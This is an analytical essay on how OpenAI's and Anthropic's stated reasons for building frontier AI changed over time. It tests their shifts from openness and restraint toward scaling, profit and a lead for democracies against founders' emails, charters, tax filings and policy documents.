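# How Anthropic's and OpenAI's stated reasons for building frontier AI changed, from restraint to a lead for democracies

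## The question and how it can be tested

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Both first presented themselves as developers who would put safety ahead of speed and profit, and both have since changed their public reasons for building AI. The change is sharper at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said the company generally did not publish research on making AI more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, said, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment."

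The two sentences are compatible when read strictly. In the 2023 sentence, Anthropic gave a reason for not publishing certain research. It did not promise to stay away from the most advanced models, and it argued in the same document that safety research needs them. Someone could also want democracies to lead and the whole field to move more slowly. But in 2023 Anthropic worried about speeding up AI progress, and by 2026 it was warning governments about what would follow if the United States failed to stay ahead. OpenAI has changed at least as much, from a nonprofit without shareholders to a company that investors value at over a trillion dollars. Did the two companies learn something that changed their minds, or did they adopt reasons that suited a business they meant to build anyway?

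### The two companies

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was, and still is, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the organisation added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned it into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes that legal form as one for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. When the change took effect, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and replace the company's directors. Microsoft held roughly 27%, a stake OpenAI valued at about $135 billion, and current and former employees and other investors held the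 rest. OpenAI raised a further $122 billion in March 2026 from backers including Nvidia and Amazon. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that by November revenue was running at about $50 billion a year and OpenAI planned to list its shares in 2027.

Anthropic's seven founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation whose purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders jointly control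 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at about $119.5 billion, including $26.0 billion from a private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC alongside the public one. The market valued the company at $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

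Both companies have also committed to spend far more than they earn. Deutscher cites a July report that OpenAI had over $665 billion in chip and data centre commitments. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Commitments of that size give a company a strong interest in any argument for continuing to build frontier AI.

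### Terms

A *public rationale* is the reason a company gives in public for building frontier AI, whatever its private reasons. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest general capability at the time. *Restraint* means holding back research, training or release to avoid speeding up AI progress.

Several arguments favor building frontier AI over restraint. The *inevitability argument* holds that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so careful developers should be among the builders. Another argument concerns a *compute overhang*, meaning unused computing power that would allow a sudden jump in capability once someone used it. If this danger is real, steady progress now may be safer than a pause followed by a sudden jump.

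Competition between AI developers can weaken or strengthen safety work. In a *race to the bottom*, each developer cuts safety work to keep up with the others. *Race to the top* is Anthropic's phrase for getting AI companies to compete on safety, so that rivals copy good practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first issued in September 2023, ties the development of more capable models to safety measures.

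The *democratic lead* is the argument that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, in advanced AI. Anthropic calls it "essential" on its *Policy* page that the most capable models continue to come from the United States and allied democracies. Dario Amodei's *entente strategy* of 2024 is a more detailed version, in which a coalition of democracies secures a lead and then offers other states the benefits under certain conditions. The argument usually comes with two policies. The first is *export controls*, US and allied rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The second is action against *distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of another. US companies call distillation an attack when someone does it at scale against their terms, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening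 thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it.

The most recent arguments concern *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, which could make progress much faster. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

### Why a change of reasons proves little

The change in rationale does little to show whether a company was following the evidence or its own interests, because both accounts predict it. A reasonable company changes its mind when the facts change, but a self-interested one can wait for the same facts and cite them. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a change by now was 0.8 for a company that follows the evidence and 0.9 for a self-interested one. Seeing the change then multiplies the odds of self-interest by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Someone who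 thought the two accounts equally likely beforehand would now put the probability of self-interest at about 53%.

Courts treat shifting explanations as limited evidence against a stated reason. In *John Zaccagnini v. Chas. Levy Circulating Co.*, a man said that his former employer had refused to rehire him because of his age. Judge Williams (2003), writing for an American appeals court, wrote that the employer's inconsistent explanations called the credibility of its stated reason into question. This did not prove the man's claim, but it was enough to let a jury decide. The parallel is imperfect because the employer had to explain one past decision, whose facts could no longer change, while OpenAI and Anthropic have been explaining an activity that has continued for years as the world changed around them. A sceptic should be concerned instead that the companies kept building ever more capable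 models while their reasons for doing so changed.

People can also sincerely believe an argument that is convenient for them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that there are "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley where people "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". A company can recruit people who already find its mission persuasive, and they will resist an argument that permits the work less than one that forbids it. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its own work on AI might have biased it towards expecting rapid progress. It also said that its approach would change as information came in. That statement counts only slightly in its favour, because it would cover a change made for any reason.

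### Four tests

More telling are the details of how each change happened. Four of them are worth checking every time: order, sensitivity, cost and acknowledgement.

The first test is whether the evidence was available before the change. If a company attributes its new position to Chinese progress, that progress must have come first. Facts that emerged later may justify keeping the position, but they cannot have caused the change. Failing this test seriously damages the company's account, while passing it adds little support, since a company looking for an excuse would also have to wait until one existed. Dating the evidence takes care, because a laboratory may know from its own experiments what the public learns months later. It may also act on a forecast, in which case the relevant evidence is a record of that forecast from before the decision. If the evidence had been available for years,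 something else probably determined when the company changed its position.

Sensitivity is harder to establish because it concerns what the company would have concluded if the evidence had been different. There is partial evidence if the company said in advance what would change its mind, or if the facts later turned against its argument and outsiders could see how it responded. It is a bad sign if an argument leads to the same recommendation whatever the facts are. If a rival close behind is a reason to hurry, and a rival far behind is a reason to hurry and lock in the lead, then the rival's position does not affect the recommendation. But a conclusion that survives the loss of one argument is not necessarily dishonest. It may have rested on other arguments from the start, and the fair check is whether the company had already mentioned them.

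Then there is cost: does the new reason ever recommend something that loses the company money? Kreps told ABC News that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". The idea has a longer history in the study of international relations. In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who then sat on OpenAI's board, applied it to AI for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down, and they distinguished four ways of incurring one:

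- tying one's hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test models
- sinking costs at the outset, for instance in testing facilities
- taking on instalments that fall due later, such as continuing to account for the use of chips in data centres
- paying up front for something that can earn its cost back, such as models whose workings are easier to interpret

The last kind is the weakest evidence of motive, since a purely commercial company might make the same investment. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics (2023)* describes a related problem, "fakeability", or how hard it is to send a signal successfully without taking the action that should go with it. A pledge not to sell a product is easy to fake in this sense if the company had no plans to sell it.

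The sum a company gives up must also be counted net of what it gains, since a rule that costs its sponsor a little and its competitors a lot may leave the sponsor better off. Even a real loss can be given a commercial explanation. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's limits on military use of its models are a way of cultivating a reputation for responsibility that strengthens its market position. That could be right, but if every sacrifice counts as marketing, no conduct could be evidence against the commercial explanation, and it would fit any company as well as it fits Anthropic.

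The simplest test is acknowledgement, or whether the company said that it had given up its old position. Under American law, a federal agency that reverses a policy must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing course, though it need not show that its new reasons are better than the old ones. Open acknowledgement lets outsiders compare the two positions and ask what happened in between. Silence suggests that the company forgot the old position or expected the comparison to harm it. Neither acknowledgement nor silence reveals the motive, since a company can be frank about a change it made for money. The test also works only if the old position was definite enough to abandon, and Anthropic's 2023 sentence about publication committed it to less than a quick reader might suppose.

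The tests of order and acknowledgement rely mostly on dated documents, so people who disagree about the companies can still agree on the results. The tests of sensitivity and cost bear more directly on motive but require more guesswork.

### An invented case

A hypothetical fishing company, Northbay, promises in year one not to trawl a spawning ground, to spare the fish. In year five it sends trawlers in. It says that foreign fleets will soon fish the ground carelessly, so a careful local fleet should get there first.

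Northbay passes on order, because harbour records show foreign boats near the ground in year three, before it changed its policy. But it waited two years to make the change, and its accounts show that in year five it took delivery of three large trawlers bought on credit, which could also explain the decision. It does badly on sensitivity. The foreign boats go home in year six under a new treaty, but Northbay keeps trawling, now in case they return. That would be more reasonable if the treaty ran for only one season. The result on cost is mixed. Northbay campaigns for a closed season that would take a tenth of its own catch, but the foreign fleet can only make the trip in those months and would lose its entire catch. Northbay also does badly on acknowledgement. It removes the old promise from its website, and its next annual report says the company has always believed in responsible fishing.

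Northbay would pass a test based only on order and fail one based only on acknowledgement. Together, the results favour convenience as an explanation of the timing, because the trawlers bought on credit explain what happened in year five better than the boats sighted in year three do. The results do not show that the worry about foreign fleets was fake. The closed season cannot settle that, since a company would have asked for it whether it cared about the fish or about its rivals. Minutes showing the directors arguing about foreign boats at a board meeting in year three would help a great deal.

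### What the record leaves out

Minutes of that sort seldom reach the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have published many essays, policies and submissions to governments, but their private reasons are known only from leaks, court exhibits and the accounts of former staff. People who leak memos choose which ones to release, and lawyers pick exhibits to win a case. Former employees may resent the company or own shares in it. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of its early emails public, while far less of Anthropic's early correspondence has come out, so a shortage of embarrassing documents about Anthropic is weak evidence that none exist.

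Public statements also vary with their audience. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's share-sale filing mentioned existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) only briefly. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible. A filing for investors and a policy paper for officials can differ this much in the same month even if nobody at the company has changed their mind. It is therefore safer to compare statements of the same kind made to similar readers some years apart.

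## OpenAI, 2015–2019: from open non-profit to a company that needed billions

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the founding statement by Greg Brockman, the technology chief, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director. They wanted to advance digital intelligence in whatever way would most benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which they argued would let researchers concentrate on doing good. OpenAI would strongly encourage its staff to publish and would share any patents with the world. Brockman and Sutskever also thought it important to have "a leading research institution" that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests when human-level AI came within reach. So OpenAI meant to lead the field from the start. Its funders had committed $1 billion, and it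 expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

The statement did not mention Google, the company that worried the founders most. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' private messages from Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. In May 2015, six months before OpenAI existed, Altman made the inevitability argument to Musk. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, and in February 2016 Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he drafted a milder version for the *New York Times*, saying that no single company or person should control AI and "that is why we created OpenAI".

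### Why openness counted as safety

Brockman explained the connection in March 2016, in answers he prepared for a *Wired* fact-checker. He argued that if many people had systems of about the same ability, they could keep any one bad actor in check, and that giving research away would help spread that ability. The argument holds only if AI improves gradually enough for others to keep up. Defence must also be about as easy as attack, because a balance of power is little help against a weapon that works the first time.

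On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a blog post on the dangers of open AI. Sutskever conceded that, if AI improved in a sudden leap and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, published research would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. As AI came closer, he wrote, it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI need not share the science. He added in parentheses that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

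The founders were fairly candid in public that openness had limits. Brockman told *Wired* that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later. The founding statement promised to spread AI only as broadly "as is possible safely", a qualification missing from the draft Altman had sent Musk three days earlier. They were less candid about recruitment. When OpenAI (2024) publicly answered Musk's lawsuit, it quoted Sutskever's email against him, but the quotation in the main text stopped just before the words about recruiting.

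### The price of staying in front

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that missing ideas were the main obstacle to AI, and that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and the program kept improving as it got more computing power. He explained that until recently a big cluster could only run more experiments at the same time, so a university could still compete with Google, but new methods let hundreds of chips work on one experiment. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

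On 12 July he estimated what this would cost. He said OpenAI should go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million in equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. The next day Brockman met Musk and reported that Musk doubted the nonprofit was still the right structure. Brockman and Sutskever agreed with Musk.

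Donors could have covered the first year's costs, so the case for a company rested on OpenAI's forecast of later costs. According to OpenAI's 2024 reply, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others in total, about a seventh of the $1 billion it had announced. Musk had proposed the $1 billion figure because the $100 million that Altman and Brockman planned to raise would sound "hopeless" beside Google's spending. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* accepted the $1 billion figure without question.

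The first attempt to create a for-profit entity failed in a dispute over control. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told him that his terms could let him become a dictator over AGI. They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their own decisions. Musk stopped funding OpenAI, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries. Everyone then said they supported the nonprofit again. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

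In January 2018 Musk declared OpenAI "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, gave him a reason to give up openness. He wrote that a laboratory that kept publishing when it could not compete might be making things worse, because Google could copy each advance and apply it at a larger scale. OpenAI had adopted publication partly to stop one company from dominating, but it would then be helping Google.

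### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others bring about AGI that benefits everyone.

OpenAI feared that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

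Few ordinary companies would offer to let a competitor win, but OpenAI kept a lot of discretion over when its promise would apply. The Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival shares OpenAI's values or how likely the rival is to succeed. The clause requires nothing if the leading project is careless, nor does it require OpenAI to slow down when it is ahead. In CSET's terms, the promise ties OpenAI's hands, but loosely, since OpenAI could nearly always argue that the conditions had not been met.

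OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. This matches Sutskever's 2016 argument. The statement does not include the commercial argument for publishing less that Karpathy had made ten weeks earlier.

The clause on technical leadership had the largest financial consequences. In it, OpenAI argued that to influence how AGI affects society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. The argument has some merit, since governments listen to people who have built the technology, and safety researchers cannot examine a system they do not have. But a laboratory that acts on this belief also advances the cutting edge, which makes influence more expensive for everyone and feeds the race that OpenAI warned about in the neighbouring clause. It then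 has to keep spending whatever is needed to stay at the frontier.

In the Charter, OpenAI declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and said it expected to need "substantial resources", but it did not promise to remain a nonprofit. Altman was working on the Charter's safety promises and on fundraising at the same time. In late March, about a week before he sent Musk the draft, he was already designing an investment for four or five large corporations, with returns capped at 50 times the stake.

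The stop-and-assist clause probably still stands in late 2026, though OpenAI no longer gives it prominence. OpenAI still cited it as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, writing only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026) noticed the omission the next day in *OpenAI just changed its principles*. Yet Altman did not repeal the Charter, and OpenAI's website still carried the clause word for word on 24 June. By then OpenAI (2026) was describing its five new principles as the guide to its work, and none of them contains the promise.

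### The billions

OpenAI published its evidence on computing, *AI and compute* (2018), on 16 May 2018, a month after the Charter. In it, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. (AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) gives the figure as first published, 3.5 months.) Computing power had grown by a factor of more than 300,000, compared with about 7 if it had doubled every two years. Most of the growth came from researchers using, and paying for, more chips in parallel.

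The dollar cost of this growth was much less certain. Amodei and Hernandez thought the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions to buy. If the figure was $5 million in 2018, computing power per run kept growing tenfold a year, and chips gave twice as much computing per dollar each year, spending on hardware for one run would grow fivefold a year, to about $3 billion by 2022. But researchers with a larger sample later estimated that computing power per run doubled about every six months, or grew fourfold a year. With the same assumption about chips, the 2022 figure would be $80 million. Neither figure includes the many smaller experiments around a large run or the cost of serving users.

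OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* ends with a list of important results that needed little computing. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By OpenAI's figures, that work used roughly a twenty-thousandth as much computing as the largest run. Good ideas could still be cheap to develop, but turning them into the most capable system in the world was becoming very expensive.

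On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The company would need to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, twice the cap Altman had considered a year earlier, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors also signed agreements that OpenAI LP's obligation to the Charter came first. Some critics were unimpressed by the cap, since TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before it applied.

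Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement five days earlier. The draft said that OpenAI had not been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit, and that the founders had feared a conventional for-profit would mean giving up the mission. The published version said only that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. It also left out the draft's statement that OpenAI was open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing" before it had built safe AGI, although Altman's covering email mentioned talks about a multi-billion-dollar investment.

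Four months later OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, which became its exclusive cloud provider. Brockman wrote that selling a product was the most obvious way to cover costs but would change OpenAI's focus. Instead, he wrote, OpenAI would license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising it. Microsoft (2019) promised that the partnership would "accelerate breakthroughs in AI". Three years earlier, Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing in exchange for $10 million and some help with promotion. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotion.

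### The mission in the tax filings

American charities describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use it to judge whether they should keep their tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Return for | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans and capabilities openly |
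| 2018 | Dropped the sentence about open sharing and belonging to a larger community |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Changed from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself |
| 2022 | Added that AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | Cut the text to one sentence: ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, emphasised the loss of "safely". That loss is weak evidence of a change in mission, because OpenAI had added the word only in 2022 and the sentence that remained comes almost verbatim from the 2018 Charter. But the 2024 edit also removed the goal of safe AI technology, which had been there in some form since the first tax return. More oddly, OpenAI kept the line about financial return through its tax return for 2023, four years after it had told investors they could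 earn a hundred times their investment. The line was literally true of the nonprofit, which had no shareholders, but by then the nonprofit controlled a company that did.

### A discovery, or a reason to raise money?

OpenAI gave up both its openness and its purely non-profit structure in these years, and computing costs can explain only the second change. Sutskever planned the retreat from openness in January 2016, when he still thought computing power was secondary, so his safety argument came before the need for expensive computing. OpenAI acknowledged the retreat in its Charter before most of it happened, but gave only the safety reason. It left out the competitive reasons, which were that openness had helped with hiring and that by 2018 secrecy looked likely to help against Google.

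The evidence on computing also came shortly before the change in structure. Other people shared the view in Sutskever's 2017 emails, which a sceptic could discount because they asked OpenAI's largest donor for money. Karpathy, who no longer worked for OpenAI, pointed out that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing. Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published because it undercuts his lawsuit. There is therefore a strong case that the costs were a real discovery. What OpenAI and Anthropic now spend also shows that the forecast was right about the direction of costs.

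The case that OpenAI fitted its safety language to a need for capital rests on what its founders said about appearances. In a January 2018 email, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and proposed keeping it partly by trying to remain a nonprofit and owing a fiduciary duty to humanity. The Charter, published ten weeks later, included the fiduciary duty but no commitment to remain a nonprofit. In a November 2017 journal entry, he had acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to the nonprofit if it became a benefit corporation months later, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. These statements don't prove cynicism. Brockman also wrote in the January email that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and someone who believes that has good reason to care about public trust too.

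In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the court had to consider whether the founders' messages had created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman had broken it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI maintained that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground. The dismissal left both questions about the trust unsettled, and Musk's lawyer told reporters he would appeal (Michigan Public, 2026).

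The best evidence that the founders gave something up for their stated aims is that they refused Musk in 2017 and lost their main funder, though accepting would also have meant losing their own say over the company. The profit cap is weaker evidence, because it would have taken money from investors only after enormous success, and OpenAI removed it in the 2025 restructuring, when such success had become imaginable. The nonprofit still held substantial wealth afterwards, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) ranks it as the wealthiest American charity. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) argues that leading AI companies, whatever their legal form, end up favouring financial interest when it conflicts with the public good.

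OpenAI does worst on sensitivity. Its founders did change their view of the right legal structure in response to evidence, since they began as a nonprofit when they thought ideas were the bottleneck and looked for investors when they thought it was chips. But they decided to aim for the frontier before they knew how much it would cost, and they kept that aim when they learned it was expensive. In the published emails, the founders consider donations, a merger with a chip maker, a sale of digital tokens and capped investments, while Musk pushes for a merger with Tesla. Nobody proposes a smaller OpenAI that would stay behind the frontier and study other people's models.

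## Anthropic, 2021–2023: safety research on large models without speeding up progress

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic, unlike OpenAI's founders, discussed the option of staying behind the frontier and explained why it would build frontier models instead. It published the document on 8 March 2023, more than two years after its founders had left OpenAI, so their reasons for leaving are known mostly from later interviews.

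### Why the founders left

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, he said that he and his future co-founders had been among the first to accept the scaling hypothesis, which holds that a fairly simple AI system gets better at all kinds of mental tasks when developers give it more computing power and data. They had measured this on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and they expected it to hold for models costing up to $10 billion. He said OpenAI's leaders generally agreed. But he thought developers had to make such important technology reliable and be careful about how people and governments used it, and he did not feel that OpenAI's leaders took this seriously.

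Elsewhere he has talked more about trust. Fortune (2023) wrote that he quit to build "a more trusted model". The Decoder reports him saying that he left because he had stopped believing the leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg there was no point arguing with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026).

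In September 2026, the journalist Kevin Roose published an account of the split in *The Atlantic*, based on interviews with more than 150 people and summarised in Chinese by 龙 in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Roose traces the distrust to 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever considered raising money by auctioning rights to OpenAI's future AGI to governments. That December, Amodei wrote to them that the plan would intensify an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

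The two sides clashed again over Microsoft's $1 billion investment. Amodei wanted to protect the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. OpenAI would most likely keep that promise by letting the other project take it over, so he insisted that Microsoft have no veto over a takeover. Altman told him Microsoft would not agree.

eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes a dispute over how fast to move and who should be in charge. Amodei's own accounts fit the second half of that description better than the first. To the Council on Foreign Relations he complained about the leadership's attitude, not about the size of OpenAI's models, which he had done a great deal to increase. Before the seven founders resigned in December 2020, they used a private chat group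 to work out which researchers to take, where to raise money and how many chips they would need, according to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another Chinese summary of Roose's article. They left to build large models under different management.

Amodei's caution about publishing also dates from his time at OpenAI. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in *The Information*, describes him pushing for reviews of information hazards (accurate information that could help people do harm) while OpenAI still encouraged its staff to share research. He also kept much of his team's code private. Anthropic's rationale therefore does well on the test of order, because before its founders had a company to finance, they already believed that larger models would be far more capable and that openness about them could be dangerous.

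### Why study the largest models

The argument in *Core views* starts from Anthropic's forecast that the computing power used to train the largest models would grow about a thousandfold over the next five years. Anthropic thought this and other trends supported a more than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It said that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably, and that checking them would get harder as they improved. It compared this difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's.

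The next step is that safety research needs experiments. Researchers who rely on theory alone may worry about problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Anthropic admitted that this did not settle the matter, because one could imagine doing the experiments on small, cheap models. It gave four reasons why small models would not be enough:

- The most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability.
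- Some safety methods work only on large models. In *Constitutional AI*, for example, a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles, which requires a model that can judge well.
- Researchers need to see how both the dangers and the safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this can probably come only from large models.

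All four are reasons to study large models, which someone could do without building them. Anthropic argued in a footnote that it had to develop its own because some safety work requires changing a model's training or examining its internal workings, and a customer who pays to use a rival's model can do neither. It did not consider whether other companies might give outside researchers deeper access.

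Anthropic acknowledged that building frontier models for safety research could speed up the arrival of the dangers it wanted to study. It wrote that it must "make every effort" to avoid hastening the deployment of dangerous technology. But it also argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier, which would slow vital research.

The argument is stronger for working on large models than for working on the largest. Thousandfold growth in five years is about fourfold a year, so a laboratory one year behind would train its models with a quarter of the leaders' computing power, and one two years behind with a sixteenth. By comparison, Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 took about 250 times as much computing as GPT-2. When Anthropic also posted the document on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, an employee told readers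 that even seemingly abrupt changes in models tended to unfold over a tenfold increase in computing. At fourfold a year, that takes about 20 months, so a laboratory one year behind would usually have seen a new danger begin to emerge.

By then, the leading companies might have been selling models with that danger for months. Wanting to find problems before anyone releases them is a good reason to be at the front, and the employee would not rule out much more sudden changes. How close to the front Anthropic needed to be therefore depended on how abruptly dangers appear, which nobody knew, and Anthropic never wrote down how close would be enough.

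### Three scenarios

Anthropic described three possibilities for how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and what it would do in each. It did not claim to know which was correct.

| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely sufficient, and the main risks are misuse, job losses and shifts in power | Speed up beneficial uses and perhaps help policymakers with the wider effects |
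| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful AI |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods cannot work, and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions can prevent dangerous AI |

Anthropic added that in a "near-pessimistic" case, the right course could be to halt AI progress while safety research caught up. It warned that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems existed, so it promised to "always act under the assumption" that the worst case might be true unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

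When readers of Anthropic's post on LessWrong asked how likely the company thought each scenario was, an employee declined to give official odds but wrote that the staff's views averaged out to roughly equal weight on each. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying", and wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario. Yet Anthropic was leaning towards the easier scenarios in its research for the time being, partly because progress there seemed easiest.

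Anthropic's position was therefore only partly sensitive to evidence. It said in advance that some findings should lead it to call for a halt, and few companies describe the facts that would make their main business a mistake. But it would train frontier models for now in all three scenarios. It named no measurement that would show which scenario was real, and it said that evidence for the worst one might come too late.

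One LessWrong commenter thought that spreading belief over every scenario gave Anthropic enough "wiggle room" to conclude that building larger models was good, whatever the objection. The commenter argued that if abilities emerged unpredictably, a prudent company would stop and work out which abilities had appeared between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and why, before continuing. In 2026, another reader called this a missed opportunity, because newer gains in ability had become much harder to define and study. Anthropic could have answered that a pause by one company would not stop the others. Even so, the proposal would have given Anthropic a definite result to wait for, and *Core views* did not specify one.

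### What Anthropic promised in writing

Anthropic committed to less restraint in writing than its reputation suggested. Its rule against publishing covered only capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI better at any sort of task, and applied only "generally". The company also said it would "aim to be thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier abilities, even without publishing how they worked. It reported that it had trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

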